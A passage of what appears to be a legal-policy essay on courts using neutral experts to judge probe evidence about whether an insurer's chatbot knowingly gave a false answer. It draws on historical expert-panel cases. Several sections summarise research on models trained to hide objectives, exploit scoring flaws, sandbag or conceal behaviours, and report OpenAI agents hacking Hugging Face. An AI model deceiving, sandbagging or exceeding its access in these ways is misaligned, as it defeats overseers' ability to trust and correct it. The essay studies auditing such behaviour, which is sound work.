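The first instruction prevents the neutral from testing a different system. The second and third keep the two findings separate and make her address the alternatives the insurer's expert will raise. The fourth requires an error rate, not just a general assurance that the method is accurate. The fifth keeps jurors from mistaking one specialist's opinion for the view of the field. The sixth leaves the law of fraud to the judge and jury. It is the judge's choice, because federal rules don't forbid experts to give opinions on the ultimate issue in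 a case.

Some findings may depend on facts that only the jury can decide. In *Oracle v. Google*, the parties disagreed about whether Google's accounts had counted certain costs twice. Kearl thought Google's expert was probably right, but he accepted that this was for the jury to decide and offered to adjust his damages estimate to match its finding. The neutral in the insurer case could do the same if the parties dispute which instructions the chatbot was following when it answered the customer. She would report her test results under each version, and the jury would decide which was true.

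Both sides should comment on a draft of the order before the neutral starts work. The insurer might point out that the second question omits an explanation its expert intends to offer, and the customer might object that the fourth requires tests nobody can run because the developer has retired the model. Such problems are much easier to fix at this stage than during the neutral's testimony.

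## Finding and testing a neutral expert on a model's internals

Even a well-drafted order appointing a neutral expert is useless if nobody suitable will accept. The judge in the insurer case needs someone who can train and test probes on a large model and has no stake in the result, and few people meet both conditions. But researchers can build models with hidden properties that they already know, so a judge can ask a candidate to demonstrate her skill on one before the trial. Such a test is impossible in many fields that courts rely on.

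### Why few specialists are independent

Cen and colleagues warn that independent experts on AI are becoming scarcer. Nobody seems to have published a count of where interpretability researchers work, but the affiliations on recent papers give some idea. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for finding hidden behaviour in language models. Five of its eleven authors worked at the AI developer Anthropic, and another five belonged to Anthropic's fellowship programme. The last was at the University of Freiburg and MATS, a research training programme. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists a March 2026 donation from OpenAI of access to OpenAI products, worth an estimated $120,000.

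Other papers come from outside the industry. The stress tests of lie detectors by von Klinski and colleagues came from universities and research institutes in Germany and Ireland, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* came from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. A few papers can't represent the whole field, but they suggest that independent specialists exist and that a judge will have to look for them.

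A salary or shares from the company that built the disputed model should rule a candidate out. A job at a rival developer is also a problem, because the rival might gain from the company's embarrassment or fear a precedent that could be used against its own products. Free access to models is so common that excluding everyone who has had it could leave no candidates. The judge should therefore have candidates disclose their jobs, shares, grants, free computing credits, job applications and regular co-authors, and let both sides comment.

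Specialists also disagree about which methods to trust. Some study a model by varying its prompts and reading its answers, while others examine its activations. A neutral who prefers prompts might dismiss the customer's probe before examining it, and one who has built her career on probes might be too lenient with it. The judge can ask each candidate what result would convince her that a probe had detected falsehood and what result would convince her that it had not, because a candidate who can answer only one of these questions has probably made up her mind.

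### Where a judge might look

Universities are the obvious place to start looking for a neutral expert. A professor can work there without having a developer as an employer or client, although many professors take industry grants or send their students to work at the large companies. Universities also tend to have less computing power than developers, but the court can make the parties pay for what the expert needs.

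The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, employs specialists in model internals but has close links to developers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. Ten of its thirteen authors worked at the institute, two at the research nonprofit FAR.AI and one at Anthropic. The British government has also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute might hesitate to take part in a private American lawsuit that could damage those relationships.

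The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The department's employees generally need permission to testify about their official work in private suits, so a judge may learn more from the center's published methods than from its staff.

METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, has not accepted funding from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free model access from them. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The UK institute is one of its funders, so the two are not entirely independent sources of advice. METR also studies what agents do more than what their activations represent.

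Anyone who needs a developer's permission for the next project is under pressure to stay on good terms with that developer. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits. It also discloses that METR relies on good relationships with companies, and that the wish not to discourage future cooperation "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. Few organisations are so candid, and METR stands by its conclusions.

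Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, takes money from the companies it evaluates. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) says that the organisation generally asks for the market rate, refuses fees that depend on the result, and removes staff with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a for-profit company with outside investors (Apollo Research, 2026). It now develops tools for monitoring AI agents and prioritises companies at the frontier of building or using them, so it could evaluate a developer that also buys its tools.

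Payment alone should not disqualify anyone, since the parties also pay a court-appointed expert. The hope of future work is harder to deal with, because the expert will still want to work in the field after the trial. A court appointment helps by putting the judge in charge of the fee and access to the model, but it doesn't remove that incentive. For the insurer case, a university researcher with small, disclosed ties and a budget for computing looks like the best choice.

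### The AAAS programme

Some judges did not appoint experts because they did not know where to find them. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) ran a pilot project to help, called Court Appointed Scientific Experts (CASE), which The Christian Science Monitor's *When trial judges need a science teacher* reported on in 1999. *Judges Cooperating with Scientists* says CASE's job was to find qualified scientists who were willing to serve. Duke University's Private Adjudication Center developed a similar Registry of Independent Scientists, according to the National Academies.

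It is unclear how many appointments CASE produced or how long it operated. It did not make such appointments common. Christopher Robertson and David Yokum wrote in 2012, in *The effect of blinded experts on juror verdicts*, that American courts still almost never used them. CASE solved the problem of finding an expert, which only 14 of the 81 judges in Cecil and Willging's study had mentioned. That problem is probably more serious in interpretability, where a judge is unlikely to know any specialists. A similar service could be more useful today if it also collected and checked candidates' disclosures.

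### Hiding the client from the expert

Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, proposed a way for the parties themselves to present unbiased experts. Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, sets out the procedure:

1. A party confidentially pays an intermediary for an expert opinion.
2. The intermediary chooses a specialist, for example at random from a list of people it has already screened.
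3. The specialist studies the case without knowing which side asked.
4. If the opinion is unfavourable, the party may keep it private and hire an ordinary expert, or settle.
5. If the party uses a favourable opinion at trial, it must disclose every other blinded opinion it bought on the same question.

The last rule discourages parties from buying opinions until they get one they like. Robertson argues that a party disappointed by its first blinded expert will seldom pay for another, who will probably agree with the first. Even if the second opinion is favourable, the jury will hear both.

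The legal scholar Jonah Gelbach considered a simpler reform, which would make parties reveal how many experts they consulted. Robertson replies that lawyers can often predict what an expert will say, so they need to consult only one. He cites a study of doctors who often testified about birth injuries, in which only 21% divided their work about evenly between plaintiffs and defendants.

Suppose again that one specialist in four thinks it more likely than not that the insurer's chatbot represented its answer as false. If both sides buy one blinded opinion, and the two experts judge independently, there are four possible outcomes:

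| Who has a favourable blinded opinion | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the insurer | 56% |
| Only the customer | 6% |
| Both | 19% |
| Neither | 19% |

When only one side has a blinded expert, that expert holds the majority view nine times out of ten, compared with three times out of four for a single court-appointed expert picked at random. But 38% of the time the procedure gives neither side an advantage, and the jury still has to weigh either conflicting blinded experts or ordinary party experts.

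Robertson and Yokum staged a malpractice trial with two medical experts, one of whom was blinded in some versions. Their paper, *The effect of blinded experts on juror verdicts*, reports that jurors found blinded experts more credible. Having one roughly doubled a side's odds of winning and moved damages by more than $100,000 in its favour. Doubling the odds would raise the share of jurors who found negligence from 46% to about 63%, and halving them would lower it to about 30%.

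The experiment measured how well blinded experts persuaded jurors. The doctor was negligent in every version, so a blinded expert who testified for him led more jurors to the wrong answer. Blinding helps jurors only if blinded experts are right more often than ordinary ones, which is plausible, but this study did not test it. A follow-up, *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*, found that blinded experts also seemed more credible to juries that deliberated. In a criminal case, blinded experts helped the defence but not the prosecution.

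In the insurer case, the expert could guess who was paying if only the insurer could supply the model's activations, so the judge would first have to give both sides the same access. Blinding hides the client's identity but not the developer's, so a specialist who depends on free credits from the developer would still know whose product was under examination.

A judge can use parts of the idea when appointing a neutral expert under Rule 706. A scientific society could pick the expert at random from a list both sides had screened. It could also mix the customer's conversation with others and remove the labels, so the expert would not know which score mattered until she had reported them all.

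### What the neutral needs

Before appointing anyone, the judge should order the insurer to preserve the weights, standing instructions, policy documents and software settings of the system that answered the customer. If the developer has retired that version, the neutral can test a similar one, but she should explain in her report how the two differ.

She also needs the model's activations, not just its answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* measured how much activations help, using the probes trained on instructed lies. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no activations, 0.92 with 100 conversations and activations from one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and activations from one layer. Further layers usually added 0.01 or less. An insurer that fears exposing trade secrets could therefore offer activations from just one layer near the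 output, and the neutral would lose little accuracy on this kind of test.

That compromise has limits. Results for Mistral, one of the four models, kept improving as the researchers used more layers. The neutral expert must also be able to change the activations and rerun the conversation to test whether the model used the information.

The neutral needs computing time mainly to run the chatbot's model, because the probes are tiny. When the researchers had 3,000 conversations, making the probes 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035. The neutral will need enough computing time to repeat the customer's conversation many times and to run the comparison with randomised copies.

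Confidentiality terms should protect the insurer without letting it edit the findings. METR (2026) describes a policy with six levels of secrecy, from public information to information that only certain staff may see. A protective order could similarly give the full report to both sides' lawyers and experts and a shorter version to the jury. The terms of the OpenAI investigation would not suit a trial. The investigators had seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report. In court, the insurer should have to ask the judge to approve each deletion.

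The neutral should write down her test plan before she sees any result from the disputed conversation. The plan should specify the probe, layer, threshold, test cases and number of reruns, and what result would support each answer. She can depart from it if something goes wrong, but she should then report both the planned analysis and the new one.

The researchers ran each combination of access, data and computing power 64 times and plotted the best result. This is a fair way to estimate what those resources make possible, but an expert who ran 64 analyses and told a jury about only the best one would mislead the jury.

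### Testing whether experts can find a planted secret

A judge can test a candidate's skill. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three found it. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not, while others succeeded with access to the weights and training data. Because the experiment used one model and only one team had restricted access, it is unclear whether that team failed because of its limited access or its skill.

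Taylor and colleagues made the task harder by including harmless models, and their specialists could not reliably tell these from the models that were hiding their abilities. A court's test also needs harmless models, because otherwise an expert could score perfectly by accusing every model.

*AuditBench* replaced human teams with an AI agent so that the researchers could repeat the search thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and trained them not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which used another AI model to generate many varied prompts.

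Tools that read or changed activations did less well. They helped somewhat on the easier models and slightly reduced success on the hardest. One tool changed activations to make the model more honest, but models then often reported faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

Some tools produced useful clues that the agent ignored or misread. A tool's published score therefore does not show that an expert can use it well, so the judge should test the expert and her tools together.

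### What a good score is worth

In the insurer case, an outside specialist could prepare two copies of the chatbot's model. She would train one to deny cover falsely, and check that it still gave the right answer in another setting. She would train the other on incorrect policy facts, so that its wrong denials were honest errors. The neutral would receive 20 false denials from each copy, in random order and without labels. Suppose her method gives these results:

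| | Flagged as false | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 planted falsehoods | 18 | 2 |
| 20 honest errors | 4 | 16 |

The method flags 90% of the falsehoods and 20% of the honest errors. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a flag points to falsehood, is:

0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5

To use it, a juror multiplies the odds she would have given before hearing the result:

odds after the result = odds before the result × 4.5

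A juror who began with a 10% probability that the chatbot represented its answer as false has odds of 1 to 9. A flag raises the odds to 4.5 to 9, a probability of 33%. A juror who began at 50% ends at 82%. After a flag, a juror will find it "more likely than not" that the chatbot represented its answer as false only if she began above about 18%.

The absence of a flag can help the insurer. The likelihood ratio is then 0.10 / 0.80, or 0.125, which lowers a 50% probability to 11%.

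The neutral should report the ratio and leave the starting probability to the jury, because the starting probability depends on emails, complaints and other evidence outside her field. She could say that a flag is about four and a half times as likely for a falsehood as for an honest error, but she should not say that there is an 82% chance the chatbot's answer was a falsehood.

Twenty cases of each kind are too few for a precise figure. The 95% confidence interval for the 90% hit rate runs from about 70% to 97%, and the interval for the 20% false-alarm rate from about 8% to 42%. The likelihood ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 1.9 to 11. For the juror who began at 10%, the probability after a flag could be anywhere from about 17% to 55%.

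With 200 cases of each kind and the same rates, the ratio's interval would narrow to about 3.4 to 6. Adding questions takes little work once the two copies exist. But 200 denials from one copy still test only one way of planting a falsehood, so using several differently trained copies would be more informative.

### Why success on planted cases may not carry over

Even a precise score measures only how the neutral's method performed on the planted cases, and the insurer's chatbot may differ from them. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model to have one specific behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internals. A behaviour that arose gradually during ordinary training could be more spread out and harder to find. In the planted cases, the method might also have detected traces of the special training instead of falsehood.

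Success rates vary greatly with how researchers plant a behaviour. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it. The average was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also notes that it is unclear whether success on implanted behaviours transfers to natural ones.

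Probes have the same weakness. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on the type of lie used in training and 0.67 on new types. When models changed their usual answer because a user had expressed a harmful intention, probes on two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more conversations usually made performance on new types slightly worse, perhaps because the probes fit the original lies too closely.

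If the neutral's hit rate on real denials were 50% and her false-alarm rate 40%, the likelihood ratio would be 1.25. A flag would then raise a juror's estimate from 50% to only 56%, and the planted test would have greatly exaggerated the flag's value.

Varied test cases can reduce this risk. Besides testing whether a probe confused truth with obedience, von Klinski and colleagues tested whether it merely detected the answer the model was most likely to give. They showed the model examples and a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, which made a false answer more likely than a true one. They also described a character who privately believed something false, without telling the model to say it, to see whether the probe followed the character's belief.

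The specialist who prepares the insurer's test could do the same. Some honest errors should come from a chatbot under cautious instructions, and some planted falsehoods should be promises of cover instead of denials. The neutral should not know which variations to expect, and she should report her worst result as well as her average. If her method fails on planted cases, a jury has little reason to rely on it for the real one. Success on many different kinds of planted case would justify some trust, though nobody can calculate exactly how much.

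## How courts decided earlier disputes about science and machines

No court has yet had to weigh an expert's score on planted falsehoods. But judges and juries have decided other disputes about things nobody in the courtroom could observe directly, such as whether silicone made women ill, whether software made a car speed up, and whether a model's weights contain copies of songs or photographs. These cases differ in who decided them, what neutral help the judge or jury had, and what that help cost. In some, later research also makes it possible to check the answer.

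### The first breast-implant juries

By the early 1990s, thousands of American women were suing the makers of silicone-gel breast implants. Some had injuries near the implant, such as ruptures and hardened scar tissue. The scientific dispute was about whether silicone caused systemic disease, particularly disorders of the connective tissue and immune system.

Plaintiffs' experts told the early juries that silicone breast implants caused connective tissue disease. In 1991 a federal jury in San Francisco awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million against the manufacturer Dow Corning, and a year later a Texas jury awarded another woman $25 million against a different company. The first large study comparing women with and without implants, from the Mayo Clinic, did not appear until 1994, and it found no increase in these diseases among women with implants.

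The Hopkins jury also saw company documents suggesting that Dow Corning knew about leaks and had done too little testing. The company's conduct may have influenced the verdict as much as the medical testimony did, just as internal emails could determine the outcome of the insurer case.

### Four advisors in Oregon

In 1996 Judge Robert Jones had about 70 of these cases in Oregon, and the manufacturers had filed 25 motions to exclude the women's experts on systemic disease. He appointed four technical advisors to help him rule on the motions. In *Neutral Science Panels*, an evaluation for the Federal Judicial Center, Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) examined his experiment and a larger one in Alabama.

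Jones asked his first cousin, a professor of biochemistry, to find the advisors. The cousin started with about 75 names, but most of the people he contacted were too busy. Most of Oregon's rheumatologists had ruled themselves out by endorsing a newspaper article that said implants did not cause connective tissue disease. No local toxicologist was able or willing to serve, so Jones appointed a biochemist instead.

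Jones first heard the parties' experts field by field. He then gave the advisors written questions, such as whether the data supported each expert's conclusions and whether studies of well-known diseases were relevant to the unusual symptoms some women reported. After a plaintiff asked for more protection, he agreed to communicate with the advisors on the record and to let the lawyers question them about their reports. The questioning surprised at least one advisor, who had joined after Jones assured her that he planned no such hearing.

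Three of the four found little scientific support for the women's experts. The epidemiologist was kinder to the women's side, and thought its epidemiologists had generally used their field's normal methods. Jones excluded their testimony anyway. One of his reasons came from the legal standard of proof, which he turned into a threshold for relative risk (RR), the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among everyone else. On simple assumptions, the share of exposed patients whose disease came from the exposure is:

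share caused by the exposure = (RR − 1) / RR

Implants caused more than half of the cases among women who had them only if the relative risk was above 2, meaning that those women got the disease more than twice as often as women without implants. None of the 16 studies that the women who sued relied on showed a risk that high. The threshold can be harsh, because if the true figure were 1.5, implants would have caused a third of the cases among women who had them, but every one of those women would lose if she had no other evidence. Because of the threshold, an advisor could approve of a study's methods and the judge could still find its result too weak to meet the legal standard.

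Judge Jones ruled in the silicone implant cases in December 1996. *Expert Advice on Silicone Implants* (Sanders and Kaye, 1997) said he had "made legal history". The advisors' work had taken about four months and cost the parties about $76,000, including the cousin's fees. Jones suspended his final judgment until the larger panel reported. The cases then settled, so no appeals court reviewed what he had done.

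### A panel for 27,000 cases

Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama managed the pretrial stage of the federal implant cases, which eventually numbered more than 27,000. In 1994 a manufacturer suggested a neutral panel, but he declined because of the expense and the pace of new research. In 1996 the women's lawyers asked for one because they feared that local judges would appoint their own panels and exclude the women's experts court by court. The manufacturers now objected, and Pointer wondered in a footnote whether they were "mimicking Br'er Rabbit", who begged his captor not to throw him into the briar patch when he actually wanted to go there.

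Pointer appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist under Rule 706. He asked them whether the published research gave a scientific basis for concluding that implants caused disease, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with their conclusions. A separate group of six had chosen the candidates and spent about half its time checking them for conflicts of interest. It rejected anyone who had studied the effects of implants, so the experts had to learn the subject from more than 35 feet of documents.

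The panel reported in late 1998. California Healthline's *Silicone Implants* quotes its conclusion that the evidence had "so far failed to show" that the implants caused disease.

| | Oregon advisors | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Purpose | Help one judge decide which experts to admit | Record testimony for trials across the country |
| Questioning by the parties | A short hearing on the advisors' reports | Pretrial depositions, then eight days of recorded testimony |
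| Time | About 4 months | About 3 years |
| Cost | $76,000 | $940,000 for the panel, at least $1.16 million for its lawyers and $165,000 for editing the video |
| Cost per case | About $1,090 | About $84 |

The lawyers who represented the four experts cost more than the experts did. The national panel was still much cheaper per case, though many of those cases would have settled without it. Neither model suits the insurer case, where one customer is claiming for a $120,000 repair. If thousands of policyholders sued over the same chatbot, a shared panel would make more sense.

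The parties had far more opportunity to challenge the experts on the national panel. During the depositions, the women's lawyers learned that one panel member had asked manufacturers for money to support a conference on an unrelated subject. He had disclosed a $5,000 contribution from one company but not $500 from another, which had also paid him $750 to attend a half-day meeting. Nobody had screened the statistician who helped him, and a foreign subsidiary of the second company was funding some of the statistician's work.

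Pointer found that these contacts had not affected the report and refused to remove the expert, but he let the lawyers question the expert about them at length. The conflict form required panel members to report changes to the selection group, which no longer existed. A judge could easily repeat that mistake in an AI case, where a neutral might apply for a grant or accept free computing credits from a developer halfway through the work.

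The panel was supposed to produce mainly video testimony. In 1997 the Los Angeles Times' *Wars of ‘Expert Witnesses’ May Be Headed for a Truce* predicted that ordinary jurors would accept or reject the panel's conclusion. But the video editing was still unfinished in March 2001, and by then few cases remained. Most panel members thought they could have finished everything in a year with firmer deadlines.

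The written report had more effect. Pointer told Hooper and colleagues that systemic disease was no longer an issue in settlement negotiations and that payments had fallen as a result. Judges cited the report, together with other research, when they excluded experts who blamed implants for disease. One federal judge kept the panel's findings from a jury, which returned a $10 million verdict that contradicted them. The judge then overturned the verdict for lack of reliable scientific evidence. A neutral report can help settle thousands of claims without persuading a jury, though nobody can know whether this jury would have followed the panel.

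Later research has mostly supported both groups of experts. A 1999 review by the Institute of Medicine reached similar conclusions, and in 2006 US regulators let silicone implants back onto the general market. A large 2018 study did report higher rates of a few autoimmune diseases among women with implants, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) criticised its methods. Researchers have also linked some implants, mainly those with textured surfaces, to a rare lymphoma, which the panel's review of connective tissue and immune disorders did not cover.

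The panels had an easier job in one respect than a neutral in the insurer case would have. They reviewed published studies, while a specialist examining a chatbot would have to run new experiments on a system that only a few people had ever examined. Pointer's rule against choosing anyone with experience of the disputed subject would also be hard to follow, because someone who had never worked with probes could need months to learn how they fail.

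### Toyota's throttle software

Starting in 2009, many Toyota drivers complained that their cars had accelerated on their own. Toyota blamed floor mats and sticking pedals, but critics suspected the electronic throttle, which uses software instead of a cable to control the flow of air to the engine.

At the request of Congress, the US road-safety regulator enlisted NASA engineers for a ten-month study, Quality Digest reports. The government had expected to spend about $3 million on this study and a companion study by the National Academies. The engineers read more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation, according to an official statement that Lexus Enthusiast (2011) reprinted. The regulator also used complaints, warranty data and crash investigations, according to the National Academies.

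When the U.S. Department of Transportation published the result, it quoted NASA engineer Michael Kirsch, who said that NASA had "found no evidence" that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was less careful, saying there was "no electronic-based cause" for the problem, "Period," according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can’t Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota’s Electronic Throttle Control System*. NASA had acknowledged in its report that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a complex system free of faults.

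Two years later, an Oklahoma jury heard a different account. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, and a team of engineers had spent more than a year examining the source code in a secure room without internet access.

Barr testified that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop a task that controlled the throttle, and that the same task ran several of the safety checks meant to catch such a failure. When the plaintiffs' team deliberately stopped tasks in a running Camry, the throttle could stay open. He also said that NASA had worked without seeing the code on a second chip that monitored the first, and had wrongly believed that the car's memory could detect and correct corrupted bits.

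Barr's evidence was also limited, because the car kept no record of what its software was doing before the crash. He could show that the software was capable of causing the acceleration, but not that it had done so. For that, the jury had to rely on other evidence, including a long skid mark that suggested Bookout had been trying to stop. Evidence from a probe is similarly limited when it detects information in a model's activations but cannot show that the model used it.

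In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Two weeks earlier, a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota over another fatal crash, in a case that focused on the lack of a system that lets the brake override the accelerator.

The court in Bookout's case had no neutral expert of its own. NASA was neutral, but Barr, who was paid by one side, had seen more of the system. Neither NASA's independence nor Barr's greater access proves which of them was right. No neutral body seems to have repeated the study with everything Barr had, so it remains unclear what caused the crash. In the insurer case, the judge could avoid the same uncertainty by giving the neutral at least as much access as either party's expert and having her list anything she was unable to examine.

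### Whether a model contains the works used to train it

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached apparently opposite conclusions about what AI models contain. The Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, while the London court held that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, did not contain Getty Images' photographs.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had sued OpenAI a year earlier over nine songs (AFP, *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*, 2025). Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics (Klos, *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, 2025), but they disagreed about whether the models had memorised them.

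The court answered that from ChatGPT's outputs, without a probe. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics, and TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains that the judges ruled out coincidence because of the length, complexity and closeness of the matches. Even a model with a one in ten chance of guessing each word correctly would produce a particular 25-word passage by luck only once in 10²⁵ attempts. Outputs are much weaker evidence in the insurer case, because a chatbot can easily deny cover by mistake.

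On the law, the Munich Regional Court held that memorisation counts as reproduction. It required only that someone could, with some probability, make the work perceptible again using suitable tools. German law has an exception for text and data mining, but Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court applied it only to preparing the training data, not to training the model.

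In London, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). That left a claim about importing and distributing the finished model. To win, Getty had to show that Stable Diffusion was an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability AI knew or had reason to believe so. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could be an article, but she found that the weights did not store Getty's works and were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

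That description of training doesn't rule out all memorisation. In 2023, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini extracted about a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion by prompting it with 350,000 captions of images that appeared many times in its training data. The experiment does not contradict the judge's finding, which concerned Getty's photographs.

Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* calls the technical arguments about weights decisive in London and says that the two rulings contrast sharply. The contrast looks smaller when each legal test is applied to both kinds of model:

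| Legal test | The work can be retrieved from the model | The work cannot be retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Munich: can someone make the work perceptible again? | Copy | No copy |
| London: has the model ever contained a copy? | Arguable | No copy |
| Getty's proposal: would making the model in the UK have infringed copyright? | Infringing copy if so | Infringing copy if so |

The Munich court was dealing with the left-hand column and the London court with the right, so their different findings of fact could explain the different results even if the two legal tests were the same. The definitions would matter more if a London judge had to decide about lyrics that a model reproduced only some of the time. They matter most under Getty's test, because it makes retrieval irrelevant. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy, so it could win on appeal without changing any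 technical finding.

Both disputes continued after the rulings. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026. The Munich court had seen no need to consult the European Court of Justice, which may soon address a related question in a case about Google's Gemini. One of the European court's advisers has suggested that Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

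*AI firm Stability AI wins High Court case against Getty Images* reports that Getty said its case had cost millions of pounds. The judgment came almost three years after Getty announced the suit. A neutral expert could have told either court how often a model reproduced a particular work, but not how often it had to do so to count as a copy. The word "knew" raises the same difficulty in the insurer case, so the judge should define it before anyone pays for tests that might prove irrelevant.

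### Musk v. OpenAI

The best-known AI trial so far involved much less science. Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024, claiming they had abandoned the company's charitable mission to enrich themselves. He sought remedies including up to $180 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His claims did not require anyone to examine a model's weights or activations.

Musk's only AI expert in his lawsuit against OpenAI was the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited what he could tell the jury. The nine jurors heard mostly about people during the trial, which lasted about three weeks in Oakland in April and May 2026. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that much of the testimony concerned the integrity of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive,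 Satya Nadella, testified. Jurors also saw a 2017 journal entry in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, doubted that the company could credibly claim to be committed to its nonprofit structure, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were filed*.

After about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The finding defeated his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. His claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed with them, as Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) explains. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and said substantial evidence supported it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

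The trial is therefore almost no evidence of how jurors would handle a probe. It does show that a case can end on an ordinary legal question before anyone reaches the difficult one. In the insurer case, a judge could check for such questions, including whether the customer sued in time, before spending money on a neutral.

### What a handful of unusual cases can show

These disputes are famous because the stakes were high or the procedure was new, so they are a poor guide to how often courts get technical questions right. The implant litigation is the only one in which later research does much to test the neutrals' answer. Both groups of experts gave answers that held up, but they were answering much the same question from overlapping research, so together they count as little more than one success.

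The record of neutral panels in court is too short to prove much about their reliability. If each panel is right with probability r, the chance that n independent panels are all right is rⁿ. If two out of two were right, any r above about 22% would give at least a 5% chance of that record. If one out of one was right, any r above 5% would. Panels of good scientists are surely more reliable than that, but we believe this because of what we know about how they work rather than because of their record in court.

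A few cases can still disprove a general claim. The Alabama panel shows that federal courts can organise a neutral review of a large scientific dispute, and the overturned $10 million verdict shows that a neutral report won't always reach the jury. The Toyota cases show that independent examiners may not have seen everything a party's expert saw.

Unusual cases can also reveal practical problems that a judge might not think of. Few people planning a neutral panel would have guessed that its lawyers would cost more than its scientists, or that its video testimony would arrive after most of the cases had settled. To find out how often neutrals improve decisions, researchers would also need records of ordinary appointments, including those in which the neutral was wrong.

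## Moving the question from a jury to a judge

A court that doubts jurors can handle a dispute about a probe could have the judge decide it instead. That makes sense only if judges are better than juries at choosing between conflicting experts. It may also be unlawful, because the US Constitution protects the right to a jury in most federal suits for damages.

### How often judges and juries agree

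In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges to report on 3,576 criminal trials. For each trial, the judge recorded the jury's verdict and the verdict he or she would have reached alone. In *The American Jury* (1966), they reported that judge and jury agreed in 78% of the trials, counting each deadlocked jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal. According to Valerie Hans, the rate was also 78% in civil trials. In most of the criminal disagreements, the judge would have convicted and the jury did not. In civil cases, juries showed no marked preference for either side.

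*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) partly repeated the study with 318 serious criminal trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Judges gave their view before hearing the jury's verdict. They agreed with the jury 75% of the time, ranging from 64% in Washington to 89% in the Phoenix area.

If juries often went wrong because they couldn't follow the evidence, they should disagree with judges more often in complicated cases. Judges and juries agreed in 76% of the trials whose evidence the judges rated as simple, 81% of those they rated as moderately complex, and 54% of those they rated as highly complex. Only 13 trials were in the last group, so the true rate for such trials could be anywhere from about 29% to 77%. Eisenberg and colleagues reasonably conclude that complexity explains little of the disagreement overall,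 but their study shows very little about the hardest cases, which are the ones most like a dispute over a probe.

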